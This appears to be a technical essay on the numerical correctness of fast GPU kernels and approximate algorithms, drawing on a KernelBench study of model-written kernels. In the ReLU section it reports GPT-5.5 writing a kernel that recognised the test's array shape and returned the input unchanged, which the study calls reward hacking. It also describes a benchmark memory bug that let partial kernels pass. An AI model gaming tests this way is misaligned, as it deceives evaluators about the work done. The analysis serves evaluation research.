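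Online softmax gets round this by using the largest score so far and correcting the sums whenever a larger one appears. It keeps a running maximum m, a running denominator ℓ and a running numerator a, starting from m = −∞, ℓ = 0 and a = 0. For each new score x with value v, it computes

m′ = max(m, x)
ℓ′ = ℓ × e^(m − m′) + e^(x − m′)
a′ = a × e^(m − m′) + e^(x − m′) v.

After every step, ℓ equals the sum of e^(xⱼ − m) over the scores seen so far, and a equals the same sum with each term multiplied by vⱼ. The correction preserves this because e^(xⱼ − m) × e^(m − m′) = e^(xⱼ − m′), so one multiplication converts all the old terms in a sum to the new maximum. At the end, the factor e^(−m) cancels in a / ℓ, as it does in ordinary softmax with the maximum subtracted.

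With scores 1, 3 and 2 and values 10, 20 and 30, the first score gives ℓ = 1 and a = 10. The second raises the maximum by 2, so the program multiplies both sums by e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, then adds 1 to ℓ and 20 to a, which gives ℓ = 1.135 and a = 21.35. The third doesn't change the maximum, so the program adds e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 to ℓ and 30 × 0.368 = 11.04 to a. The result is a / ℓ = 32.39 / 1.503 = 21.55, the same as the softmax-weighted average computed over the full list.

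The same rule works for blocks of scores. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, loads one block at a time into the GPU's fast on-chip memory, updates the sums, and discards the scores. Zhang and colleagues put its speedup over standard attention at two to four times, with memory use that grows in proportion to N instead of N².

FlashAttention describes its algorithm as exact because the algorithm drops no scores and approximates no weights. Its output bits still differ from those of plain attention, but the extra rounding error is small. When the running maximum stays the same, the correction factor is exactly 1 and adds no error. In 8,192 scores in random order, a new maximum appears only about ten times on average. No exponent is ever positive, so the exponentials cannot overflow.

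The one-pass version needs a special case for some inputs. Models often exclude some tokens by setting their scores to −∞. If the first block contains only such scores, m stays at −∞ and the correction factor becomes e^(−∞ − (−∞)), which evaluates to "not a number". Ordinary softmax handles the same row correctly as long as at least one score is finite.

### A variance formula that can lose every digit

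Normalization layers shift and scale a group of values so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean μ, E[(x − μ)²], where E stands for the average. Computing it this way takes two passes over the data, one for μ and one for the distances. Expanding the square gives

E[(x − μ)²] = E[x²] − μ²,

and a kernel can compute the right-hand side in one pass, by adding up x and x² together.

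The values 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 have a variance of 2/3. Near 100 million, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so the three squares round to 100,000,000, 100,020,000 and 100,040,000. Their average is 100,020,000. The mean of the original values is exactly 10,001, but its square also rounds to 100,020,000, so subtracting it from the average square gives a variance of 0. A normalization layer then divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant, usually 0.00001. The outputs should be about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, but are instead −316, 0 and 316.

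The subtraction is exact, but its result contains the errors from earlier roundings, which were tiny compared with the squares but are large compared with the difference. This is called cancellation. The relative error of the computed variance is roughly u × (1 + μ²/variance), so the formula is safe when the mean is comparable to the spread and useless in FP32 when the mean is ten thousand times larger than the spread.

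Welford's method also takes one pass, but it never forms the large squares. It updates the mean and a sum S of squared distances with each new value:

mean′ = mean + (x − mean) / k
S′ = S + (x − mean)(x − mean′),

where k counts the values so far. On the same three numbers, S goes from 0 to 0.5 to 2, and 2/3 is the correct variance. The method needs more arithmetic for each value. On a GPU, each thread can process its own share of the data, and a similar formula merges their means and sums.

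GPT-5.5 computed the variance as E[x²] − μ² in a kernel for KernelBench's Level 2 problem 37, which ends in a group normalization. Zhang and colleagues report that the kernel passed on the standard inputs with an error below 0.0001. When they tripled the inputs, the largest error was 0.236, and when they divided the inputs by 100, it was 0.089. They attribute these errors to cancellation and recommend Welford's method or a two-pass calculation.

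The recommendation is sound, but the explanation doesn't quite account for the error. Tripling every value multiplies E[x²], μ² and the variance by nine, which leaves the relative error unchanged. The kernel applies a nonlinear function before normalizing, so the ratio of the mean to the spread could shift a little. But an error of 0.236 in a normalized output would need a mean about a thousand times the spread, and tripling the inputs is unlikely to produce that. Something else in the kernel may have failed as well. The printed code omits the summation, so the cause is uncertain.

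A better test for this weakness would add a large constant to the values that enter the normalization. None of the study's hidden tests does that.

The kernel for problem 94, which Zhang and colleagues present as a success, uses the same formula and ran 1.70 times as fast as PyTorch in BF16. The formula is probably harmless there because an earlier step limits every value to between about −0.3 and 0.87. The error in the variance is therefore around a ten-millionth, far below the constant added before the square root. Whether the one-pass formula is acceptable depends on what the surrounding program guarantees about its inputs, and a kernel published on its own has no such guarantee.

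### Fewer multiplications, weaker error bounds

In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications than the definition seems to require. Divide each matrix into four blocks. The ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks, while Strassen's needs seven products and 18 additions of blocks. The top-right block of the result, for instance, is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, and Strassen computes it as the sum of two products that other blocks reuse:

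A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂.

Expanding this gives the same answer, because the two A₁₁B₂₂ terms have opposite signs and cancel. Each use of the trick reduces the multiplication work by an eighth. If a program keeps splitting the blocks in the same way, the work grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

The saving is harder to get on a GPU because adding blocks uses memory bandwidth. At the H200's peak rates, one level of Strassen on two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices saves about 0.02 ms of multiplication. If each of the 18 additions reads two blocks from memory and writes one back, the additions take about 0.09 ms in total. Under the same assumptions, Strassen breaks even at a matrix width of about 22,000 in BF16 and about 3,000 in FP32 without tensor cores. Fusing the additions into the multiplication would lower both widths.

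Strassen's method can lose accuracy because A₁₁B₂₂ has to cancel and can be far larger than the answer. For example, if the four blocks in the formula are single FP32 numbers, with A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 1 and B₂₂ = 100,000,000, the correct result is 1, which the ordinary method returns. Strassen's first product is 1 − 100,000,000, which rounds to −100,000,000. The second product is 100,000,000, so the sum is 0.

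Ordinary multiplication comes with an error bound for each entry, proportional to the sizes of the terms in that entry's own sum. Strassen's method has only a **norm-wise** bound, which limits every error in terms of the largest entries anywhere in the two matrices:

largest error ≤ c × u × (largest entry of A) × (largest entry of B),

where c depends on the size of the matrices and the number of splits. In the standard worst-case analysis, each split roughly triples the bound compared with ordinary multiplication. The error of 1 in the example is well within it, because B contains an entry of 100 million.

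Many users can accept this. If the entries are of similar size, or only the large results matter, Strassen's answers are accurate enough and the speedup is genuine. But the method can't be used where a specification requires every entry to be accurate, and the rules of the LINPACK benchmark for supercomputers also exclude it. A correctness check on random matrices with entries of similar size won't show whether a method is accurate for every entry or only for the large ones. The common scale in the Ozaki scheme had the same problem.

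Winograd convolution makes a similar trade for small image filters. Computing a 2 × 2 patch of output with a 3 × 3 filter takes 16 multiplications instead of the direct method's 36. A 4 × 4 patch takes 36 instead of 144. Larger patches save more, but the additions before and after the multiplications use larger constants and magnify rounding errors. Implementations therefore mainly use small patches, especially in 16-bit formats.

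### Identities with conditions attached

A rearrangement can also rest on an identity that holds only under some condition. For example, a transposed convolution is a layer that spreads each input value over several outputs. If the next step averages all the outputs, the program can skip the convolution, because the sum of the outputs equals the sum of the inputs times the sum of the filter weights. With inputs 1, 2, 3 and filter weights 4, 5, the outputs are 4, 13, 22 and 15, which add up to 54, or 6 × 9.

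But many such layers crop the edge of their output. If the layer drops the first value, the correct total is 50, but the shortcut still gives 54. On a large image, the edge contributes so little to the average that the error can fall within the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues had two language models audit 453 kernels that had beaten PyTorch and passed the hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged eight kernels that GPT-5.5 had not. Zhang and colleagues describe these as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions that happened to stay within tolerance. They don't give the details, but ignoring the crop is one way to make this mistake.

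In another kernel from the audit, Gemini 3 Flash removed the last step of a network that scales 32 vectors to length 1, joins them into one long vector, and then scales that vector to length 1. The joined vector normally has length √32, so the kernel divided by √32 instead of computing the length. This is correct unless one of the 32 vectors is zero or nearly so, because such a vector doesn't reach length 1 in the first scaling. The change made the kernel about 10% faster, but it fails on inputs that the reference handles. If the kernel's documentation had excluded zero and near-zero vectors, the same code would have been a legitimate optimization for a narrower set of inputs.

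### When the answer is always zero

Sometimes algebra removes the whole computation. Zhang and colleagues found three Level 2 problems in KernelBench whose reference always returned zero in their tests, and excluded them from their results. They estimated that returning zeros directly could be 30 to 200 times faster. In all three problems, GPT-5.5 detected the algebraic identity that makes the output zero.

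| Problem | Steps | PyTorch time (TF32) | GPT-5.5's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3D convolution, group normalization, mean | 1.54 ms | 71 |
| 80 | Matrix product, maximum of each row, subtract the mean, GELU | 0.386 ms | 34 |
| 83 | 3D convolution, group normalization, minimum with 0, clamp to [0, 1], dropout | 4.27 ms | 235 |

In Problem 83, taking the minimum with 0 leaves no positive values, and the clamp then raises all negative values to 0. Every value is now 0, so dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, changes nothing. The convolution and normalization therefore have no effect on the result, whatever their weights.

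Problem 23 is less clear-cut than the study claims. Group normalization gives each group a mean of zero, but PyTorch's layer normally then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The scale starts at 1 and the shift at 0, so the final average is zero before training. The study's audit reran the reference with different random seeds and inputs, neither of which changes these starting values. If problem 23 uses the standard layer, a kernel that returns zeros is correct for the untrained network but wrong for almost any trained one.

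For a problem like 83, there is a good case that returning zeros is the best possible optimization, because the function returns zero for every finite input. Compilers routinely replace an expression with its value when they can compute it in advance, and nobody calls that cheating. A programmer who found this chain of steps in a real product and deleted it would save the company money. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the benchmark's specification, not to any generated kernel. Zeros pass their hidden tests because they are the correct output.

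On the other hand, nobody wants a neural network layer that only returns zeros, so the person who wrote the reference almost certainly made a mistake. A program that reproduces the mistake 235 times faster is of no use to them. The speedup also doesn't measure skill in writing kernels, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test. On balance, returning zeros is correct, but the task is pointless. A helpful agent would return the zeros and point out that the specification looks wrong, and a benchmark should leave the speedup out of its average.

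Such tasks can noticeably raise an average. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a paper on training a language model by reinforcement learning to write faster GPU code, reports a mean speedup of 3.55 on Level 2 and a maximum of 120. According to *CudaForge* (2025), which reviewed the published solutions, the maximum came from problem 83, and the solution contains no CUDA kernel. Without that task, the mean over the other 99 would be about 2.37, while the median of 1.39 would hardly change. Geometric means are less sensitive, but adding the three excluded problems back would still raise GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 0.85 to about 0.98.

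CUDA-L1's second-largest speedup, 64.4 times, came on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, again without a custom kernel. A diagonal matrix is zero except on its diagonal, so the product just multiplies each row of the other matrix by one number. For matrices of width 4,096, this replaces 137 billion operations with 17 million. The output still depends on the input, and for finite inputs even the rounding can be the same, since adding zeros introduces no error. This is a clear example of a genuine algebraic speedup, provided the task's writer didn't intend to measure general matrix multiplication.

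The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had already tried to exclude uninformative tasks from KernelBench, but METR's re-evaluation removed 43. Some of these had outputs that reduce to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax, which is always 1 divided by the number of entries. The lab's subsequent update, *KernelBench v0.1*, was more sparing and replaced a task only if the lab couldn't repair it. It kept unusual or redundant operations when they reflected ordinary use, such as classification, or exposed interesting edge cases.

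The lab repaired most of the others. In one type of task, an averaging step left only one number per row before a softmax, so every output was 1. The lab moved the averaging step. In another, a second normalization had no effect. The lab wrote that each task "should now produce outputs that vary across inputs". But the tensor sizes that Zhang and colleagues report match the enlarged sizes in v0.1, so the three problems with constant outputs apparently remained after the repairs.

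The lab's policy seems reasonable. Real programs contain redundant steps, and a benchmark that removed every simplification would not test the useful skill of finding them. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They keep three other problems (18, 42 and 44) in which algebra alone gave speedups above 10, because the outputs of these problems still vary with the input.

### Checking an identity by machine

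Comparing floating-point outputs can't show that two formulas are algebraically equal, because a small difference might come from rounding or from a wrong formula. Some optimizers avoid this ambiguity by testing formulas on whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. This arithmetic never rounds, and its addition and multiplication obey the usual laws, so two formulas built from these operations must agree exactly if they are equal as polynomials.

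Different formulas rarely agree on random inputs. Suppose an optimizer replaces (x + y)z with the incorrect xz + y. The two differ by y(z − 1), which is zero only if y = 0 or z = 1. If a test picks x, y and z at random from p possible values, the wrong formula passes with probability below 2/p.

*PET* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to programs made of linear operations such as matrix products and convolutions, with p = 2^31 − 1, about two billion. For a program with n inputs, a wrong output value passes one test with probability at most n/p, and t independent tests reduce this bound to (n/p)^t. The paper also proves that the optimizer needn't test every output value. The optimizer divides the output into regions where the same summation limits apply and tests a few positions in each.

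This allows PET to use transformations that are only partly correct. For example, it can join two images side by side and run one convolution over the pair, which suits a GPU better than two narrow images. The results are wrong along the seam, where the filter covers pixels from both images. PET identifies the affected region and recomputes it with the original formula, which makes the program equivalent to the original. Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.5 times over existing systems. A similar correction might have made the faulty transposed-convolution kernels legitimate.

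Attention also needs division and exponentials. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to cover both, with at most one exponential on any path from input to output. Division works because every nonzero number has an inverse modulo a prime p. For exponentials, Mirage uses a second prime q that divides p − 1, and replaces e^x with ω^x, where ω is a number whose q-th power is 1 modulo p. With p = 7 and q = 3, for instance, ω can be 2, because 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. Like e^x, ω^x satisfies ω^a × ω^b = ω^(a + b), the law that makes the online softmax correction work.

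Mirage searches for faster programs and checks each candidate this way. In one case it handles a normalization that divides every entry xᵢ of a row by the row's root mean square r, scales it by gᵢ, and then multiplies by a weight matrix W. Since r is the same for the whole row, the division can wait until the end:

Σᵢ (xᵢgᵢ / r) Wᵢₖ = (1/r) Σᵢ xᵢgᵢWᵢₖ.

A single kernel can now compute r and the matrix product at the same time. Wu and colleagues measured speedups over hand-written kernels of 1.9x on an A100 GPU and 1.6x on an H100.

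The theoretical guarantee requires large primes and repeated tests. During its search, Mirage instead uses p = 227 and q = 113 and runs only one test, though it compares every element of the output. Wu and colleagues saw no incorrect program pass the test, and planned to add a stricter check for the final result.

Even a perfect check of this kind would not detect rounding errors. The formula E[x²] − μ² and Strassen's method both pass because they are algebraically exact. Online softmax would also pass with m, the running maximum, set to 0 throughout, because the correction cancels any value of m, but that version would overflow on large scores. Taking the maximum only keeps the numbers within floating-point range, a limit that doesn't exist in modular arithmetic. Mirage's list of supported operations also doesn't include a maximum.

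Postponing the division can also change the result in finite precision. Suppose a row has 1,024 entries of 1,000, all the scales and weights are 1, and both versions compute r in FP32. Dividing first turns every entry into 1, and the product is 1,024. Dividing last adds up 1,024,000 before the division, which overflows if the running sum is in FP16. An FP32 running sum avoids the overflow, so using the identity also requires choosing a suitable precision for the sum.

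The equivalence tests in PET and Mirage can't bound the rounding error over the inputs the kernel must handle. Numerical analysts have derived such bounds by hand for standard methods like Welford's and Strassen's, but an agent that invents a new rearrangement would have to supply its own.

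## When may a program skip work?

A program can also save time by leaving out part of the computation altogether. Whether that is a speedup or a substitution depends on why the missing work makes no difference to the result. There are three possible grounds:

- The work never affects the output, whatever the input.
- The work doesn't affect the output on any input that the specification promises.
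- The work doesn't affect the output on the inputs that the test happened to use.

A program can safely skip work that never matters. If it skips work that is unnecessary only for the test inputs, it is doing an easier task than the one specified. A program that relies on a promise about its inputs is harder to judge, because much depends on who made the promise.

### Half a matrix product

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports 22 verified speedups from kernels that GPT-5.6 generated for KernelBench's single-operation tasks. One of these kernels multiplies upper-triangular matrices, which contain only zeros below the diagonal. PyTorch computes the full product and then uses a mask to set everything below the diagonal to zero. The generated kernel computes only the entries on or above the diagonal, and writes 50.01%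 of the output.

That share is expected, because the diagonal and the entries above it make up n(n + 1)/2 of the n² entries in an n × n matrix, or 50.01% for n = 4,096. The mask discards the other entries whatever the inputs are, so a program can skip computing them without changing the result.

The unwritten half must still contain zeros, but a faulty test can pass a program that leaves other values there. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model to write GPU kernels by reinforcement learning and found such a bug in KernelBench. The benchmark ran the reference just before the tested kernel, which could then receive the same memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would pass, because the reference's results filled the rest. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the tested kernel first.

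Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the share of the output that a kernel writes with the share of entries that are nonzero in the reference's output. The triangular product passes this check, but a softmax kernel that wrote 0.3% of its output fails.

### Speculative decoding

Language models normally need one full run for every token they generate. Much of each run goes on reading the model's weights from memory, so scoring several tokens in one run takes little longer than scoring one. Speculative decoding uses this to reduce the number of runs. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe the procedure:

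1. A small draft model proposes a few tokens.
2. The large target model computes its own probabilities for all those positions in a single run.
3. The program goes through the proposals in order. It accepts a token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the target's probability for x and q(x) is the draft's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement token, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts every proposal, it draws one more token from the target's probabilities.

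Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The target model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes A too often, so the program accepts A with probability 0.6/0.8 = 75%. This produces A in 80% × 75% = 60% of cases. The program always accepts B, which the draft model proposes in 20% of cases. In the remaining 20%, the program rejects A and outputs B instead, because B is the only token with a higher probability under the target model than under the draft model. The output is therefore A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the target model's probabilities exactly.

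The same argument works for any number of tokens. The chance that the draft proposes x and the program accepts it is the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and the replacement step adds enough to bring the total to p(x). A poor draft model makes the program slower, but however bad it is, the distribution of the program's output stays the same for every prompt.

If the program accepts each proposal with probability α, independently of the others, then k proposals yield on average

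(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens per run of the target model. With α = 0.8 and five proposals, this is 3.69 tokens. The program actually does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as ordinary decoding, because it throws away the work on rejected tokens. What it saves is runs of the large model, so the method helps only when the hardware has arithmetic capacity to spare. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speedup of 2.6 on English–German translation with an 11-billion-parameter model, or 3.4 when the program always chose the most likely token. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently reported 2 to 2.5 on a 70-billion-parameter model.

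Leviathan and colleagues describe the outputs as identical, while Chen and colleagues claim only to preserve the distribution "within hardware numerics". The qualification matters because scoring several tokens together can change the last digits of the probabilities, just as a different batch size can. Two programs with the same output distribution will usually produce different texts when they sample at random. A check that compares the texts would reject a correct implementation, so the specification has to be about the distribution.

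### Looser acceptance rules

Every rejection slows generation, so several later methods reject fewer tokens. *Hibana* (2026), a system for running language models on personal devices, relaxes the acceptance rule only for tokens that the target model ranks near the top. It accepts these with probability min(1, e^s × p(x)/q(x)). Setting s to 0 gives the exact rule, and raising s makes the system accept more tokens.

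*Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts a tolerance from the random number that p(x)/q(x) has to reach, and varies the tolerance with the target model's uncertainty. Other methods accept any token from an allowed set of reasonably likely ones. In the two-token example, if the program replaces rejected tokens as before, these rules give:

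| Acceptance rule | Proposals accepted | Output: A | Output: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Tolerance of 0.1 | 88% | 68% | 32% |
| Factor e^s with s = 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Any token in an allowed set that contains A and B | 100% | 80% | 20% |

In the last two rows, the program returns the draft model's choices unchanged. The adaptive-rejection paper correctly objects that the exact rule wastes computation by rejecting plausible tokens at random, but those rejections bring A down from 80% to 60%.

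Changing the distribution doesn't always reduce quality. *Hibana* reports 26–43% more accepted tokens per run at s = 0.5 on one model, with no clear loss of accuracy. Its rule also prevents any token from becoming more than e^s times as likely as it is under the target model (about 1.65 times at s = 0.5). *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that a cap of this kind is mainly what preserves quality. In its coding test, a rule that capped the draft's excess scored about as well as exact decoding.

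Rules based on an allowed set did worse, but earlier comparisons hid this because these methods also exclude unlikely tokens, which can improve answers by itself. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary decoding solved 73.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A relaxed method named SpecCascade ran faster and solved 76.2%, but exact decoding with the same exclusion solved 76.9%. SpecCascade's gain over ordinary decoding therefore came from the exclusion, and its looser acceptance rule lost a little accuracy. Another method, typical acceptance, ran 16% faster than its matched baseline but solved 69.8% of the problems instead of 76.1%.

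The loss also depends on how hard the task is. For SpecCascade it was 0.38 percentage points on school-level mathematics and 6.67 on competition problems, so a test on easy questions would have missed most of it. A user may still prefer the faster rule, but calling it speculative decoding without mentioning the relaxation suggests a guarantee that it no longer has.

### Fixed shapes and known zeros

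Most neural-network layers keep the same sizes once the model is built. A kernel written for those sizes can leave out code for other sizes. The compiler can then unroll loops, writing out their steps one after another. This removes the checks on the loop counter and lets the GPU keep intermediate values in registers, its fastest memory.

The gains can be large. The model that Baronio and colleagues trained had reached a speedup of 1.19 after six attempts at a 3D convolution followed by three operations that take little compute. On the seventh attempt it made the filter size a compile-time constant, and the speedup rose to 1.93. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar kernel, written by GPT-5.5, that loops over exactly 64 channels and ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

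These two kernels handle other sizes differently. The first appears to read the filter size from the layer when it compiles, so a layer with a different filter size would get its own version. GPT-5.5's kernel handles fewer than 64 channels correctly but silently ignores any beyond the 64th. An error message for larger inputs would add almost no overhead and would keep wrong answers from going unnoticed.

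Zhang and colleagues accept shape specialization as standard practice and never vary the shapes in their hidden tests. They argue that varying them would measure robustness to new shapes instead of the quality of the optimization. This is reasonable for KernelBench because the people who set each task specified its sizes.

A program can also skip multiplications by known zeros. If both inputs of the triangular product are triangular, the entry in row i and column j needs only the terms between position i and position j of the sum. The whole product then takes about n³/6 multiplications instead of n³. Shortening the sums is safe only if the inputs are guaranteed to be triangular and finite, whereas skipping the masked half of the output is safe for any input. The inputs must be finite because zero times infinity is "not a number" in floating point, and a full product would carry that into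 its output.

The H200's peak rates "with sparsity" also require zeros in a particular pattern. Skipping zeros that are already there is exact, but a program that has to delete weights to create the pattern changes the model.

### The ReLU kernel that returned its input

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench tests it on a 4,096 × 393,216 array of random numbers between 0 and 1, none of which is negative. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns any 4,096 × 393,216 input unchanged and runs a working ReLU kernel on inputs of any other shape. The program passed the standard test with a measured speedup of 374×, the highest in the study.

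A rough calculation shows that the program can't have done the work. The array takes up 6.4 GB in FP32, so reading it and writing a result of the same size takes at least 2.7 ms at the H200's memory bandwidth. Dividing 2.7 ms by 374 gives about 7 microseconds, which is enough time to return the existing array but far too little to read it.

Zhang and colleagues exposed the shortcut by keeping the shape and multiplying the inputs by −1. Every output should then have been zero, but the program returned the negative numbers, with errors of up to 1. Testing other shapes would have missed the shortcut, because the program handles them with a correct fallback kernel. Negated inputs caught more faulty kernels than any of the study's other hidden tests.

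The study calls this deliberate reward hacking, meaning scoring well in a way the test's designers did not intend. The shape check supports that reading because it is useful only for recognizing the test. An array's shape gives no information about the sign of its entries.

### An audit of 453 fast kernels

The hidden tests can catch only the shortcuts that their inputs expose, so Zhang and colleagues also audited the 453 fast kernels that had passed. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each received the reference, the kernel's code and its measured speedup, and judged whether the kernel computed the same function as the reference.

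The judges both flagged six kernels. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone another eight. Neither objected to the remaining 405. The researchers then reviewed the six by hand, cleared two and confirmed four:

| Task | Written by | Speedup | What the kernel does differently | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution and five further steps | GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | Handles at most 64 channels | Cleared |
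| Vision transformer | GPT-5.5 | 1.7 | Handles vectors of at most 128 entries | Cleared |
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Pairs predictions with the wrong targets | Confirmed |
| Cumulative product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stops once the product reaches zero | Confirmed |
| Joining 32 normalized vectors | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Assumes that no vector is zero | Confirmed |
| LSTM (a network that reads a sequence step by step) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02 | Starts from zeros instead of random values | Confirmed |

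The verdict on the cumulative product is questionable. This task replaces each number in a row with the product of the numbers up to that point. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops multiplying when the running product becomes exactly zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6's objection was that this would fail on inputs whose running product never reaches zero, but the kernel then continues to the end of the row.

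A better objection, which GPT-5.5 raised when judging its own kernel, is that an infinity or a "not a number" after the zero changes PyTorch's result but not the kernel's. For finite inputs, the skipped multiplications can't affect the result, since zero times any finite number is zero, so the early stop seems legitimate if the specification guarantees finite inputs. But the speedup of 4.3 depends on data whose products reach zero quickly. With random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens after roughly a hundred of a row's 32,768 entries. With numbers close to 1, the kernel might have to do every multiplication.

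The hinge-loss kernel is wrong, but it may not be a hack. It multiplies each prediction by the target for its row instead of its column. The kernel still passed the test because the predictions and targets were random and unrelated, and the task returns only an average over about a billion terms. On real data, where predictions depend on the targets, this error could change the average a lot. Using the wrong target saves hardly any work, so an indexing mistake seems more likely than an attempt to exploit the test.

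The LSTM kernel is the least important of the four. Its starting values have little influence after 512 steps, and replacing them gained only 2%. The reference draws new random values whenever the caller supplies none, so two of its own runs would differ slightly.

The study counts four hacks in 453 kernels, or 0.9%, including only those that both judges flagged. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly over edge cases such as the handling of "not a number" values. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone flagged the eight transposed convolutions discussed earlier, and the study itself calls those incorrect. Adding those eight gives 12 kernels, or 2.6%.

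Zhang and colleagues regenerated the four confirmed kernels from a prompt that left out the test inputs and exact sizes, and none of the problems came back. Seeing the inputs may not have caused the problems, since an indexing mistake might disappear on any second attempt. Hiding the inputs also hides the sizes a model needs to specialize a kernel legitimately.

### What if the data really are always positive?

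KernelBench's prompt includes the function that generates the test inputs. For the ReLU problem, the prompt therefore gave GPT-5.5 both the array's size, 4,096 × 393,216, and the range of its values, 0 to 1. It seems inconsistent to let a kernel rely on the size but not on the values being nonnegative, when both come from the same line of code.

Zhang and colleagues reply that GPU kernels become fast by relying on fixed sizes, while exploiting the values has no legitimate purpose. The second claim is too broad as a general rule, because programs routinely exploit known values. For example, a compiler may remove a ReLU that directly follows another ReLU, since the first has already set every negative number to zero.

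A better reason to treat sizes and values differently is that engineers usually fix the sizes when they build a model, but the values arrive only when somebody uses it. Nobody would include a ReLU in a model if its inputs could never be negative. The random numbers in the prompt are therefore much more likely to be a convenient sample than a guarantee about the values the program will receive.

Suppose, however, that a company's deployment data are never negative. If the storage format ensures this, as an unsigned format does for pixel brightness, the company can guarantee it and the shortcut gives the right values. If the company has only observed no negative values so far, the shortcut is risky, because one could still arrive and the shortcut would give no warning. Observing a million independent values with no negatives would put the rate of negatives below about three in a million with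 95% confidence, provided future data resemble past data.

The program could check for negative numbers itself, but it would have to read the whole array. Since ReLU spends its time reading and writing, skipping only the writing can at best double the speed.

Even when the inputs are guaranteed to be non-negative, the shortcut behaves differently from PyTorch's ReLU because it returns the original array instead of a new one. If a later step overwrites the result, it overwrites the input as well. Making a copy would avoid this, but copying moves as much data as ReLU does and would remove nearly all of the speedup. The shortcut is therefore legitimate only if whoever owns the specification promises non-negative inputs and allows the output to share memory with the input. Under those conditions, the obvious step is to delete the ReLU from the model, and a matched baseline would have done so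 too.

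## When is an approximate algorithm an acceptable replacement?

An approximate algorithm changes the result on almost every input, usually by a small amount, whereas skipping work can leave the result unchanged, at least on the inputs that a specification guarantees. The algorithm is approximate because its result would differ from the reference even in exact arithmetic, so higher precision reduces its rounding error but not the error from the approximation.

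### Rerunning the method in FP64

One way to test whether the gap between the new method's results and the reference's comes from rounding is to run both on the same inputs with every number in FP64. FP64's unit roundoff is about half a billion times smaller than FP32's, so a gap caused by rounding should shrink by roughly that factor.

The one-pass variance formula passes this test. For three values with a variance of 2/3, it returns 0 in FP32 and 0.66666667 in FP64.

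A kernel that converts its inputs to FP16 internally will still show a gap in this test until someone removes the conversion. A small remaining gap can also be harmless. Software usually computes e^x with a polynomial, and one designed for FP32 might be wrong in the eighth digit however precisely the machine evaluates it. If the remaining gap is much smaller than the rounding error of the format in which the program will run, users can treat the method as exact.

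A large gap between the two programs' outputs in FP64 shows that they compute different functions on those inputs, but not whether the programmer chose an approximation or made a mistake.

### Two versions of GELU

GELU is an activation function, a simple nonlinear step that many neural networks apply to each number between their larger layers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as

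GELU(x) = x Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most x. They also give a cheaper approximation:

GELU(x) ≈ 0.5x (1 + tanh[√(2/π) (x + 0.044715x³)]).

The two forms differ most near x = ±2.7, by about 0.00047. This agrees with the documentation of MLX, a machine-learning library, which lists a maximum error below 0.0005 for x between −6 and 6. The table compares this difference with the largest error that rounding the result could introduce.

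| | x = 2.7 | x = −2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact form | 2.69064 | −0.00936 |
| Tanh form | 2.69111 | −0.00889 |
| Gap between the forms | 0.00047 | 0.00047 |
| Largest rounding error in FP32 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000000005 |
| Largest rounding error in FP16 | 0.001 | 0.000004 |
| Largest rounding error in BF16 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |

At x = 2.7 and x = −2.7, the approximation error is thousands of times larger than the rounding error in FP32, and rerunning the approximation in FP64 still leaves an error of 0.00047. At x = 2.7, the approximate and exact answers round to the same number in FP16 and in BF16. At x = −2.7, they are seven BF16 steps apart, a relative error of 5%. That probably matters little in a BF16 network, because the next layer adds this small number to larger ones with larger rounding errors.

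Which form of GELU counts as the reference depends on the software. PyTorch uses the exact form by default, according to *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI* (2024), while JAX defaults to the tanh form. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves used the tanh form in every experiment in their paper. For a model trained with the tanh form, that form is the specification, and the "exact" GELU departs from it. Someone who moves such a model from JAX to PyTorch and keeps the default settings unintentionally changes the function.

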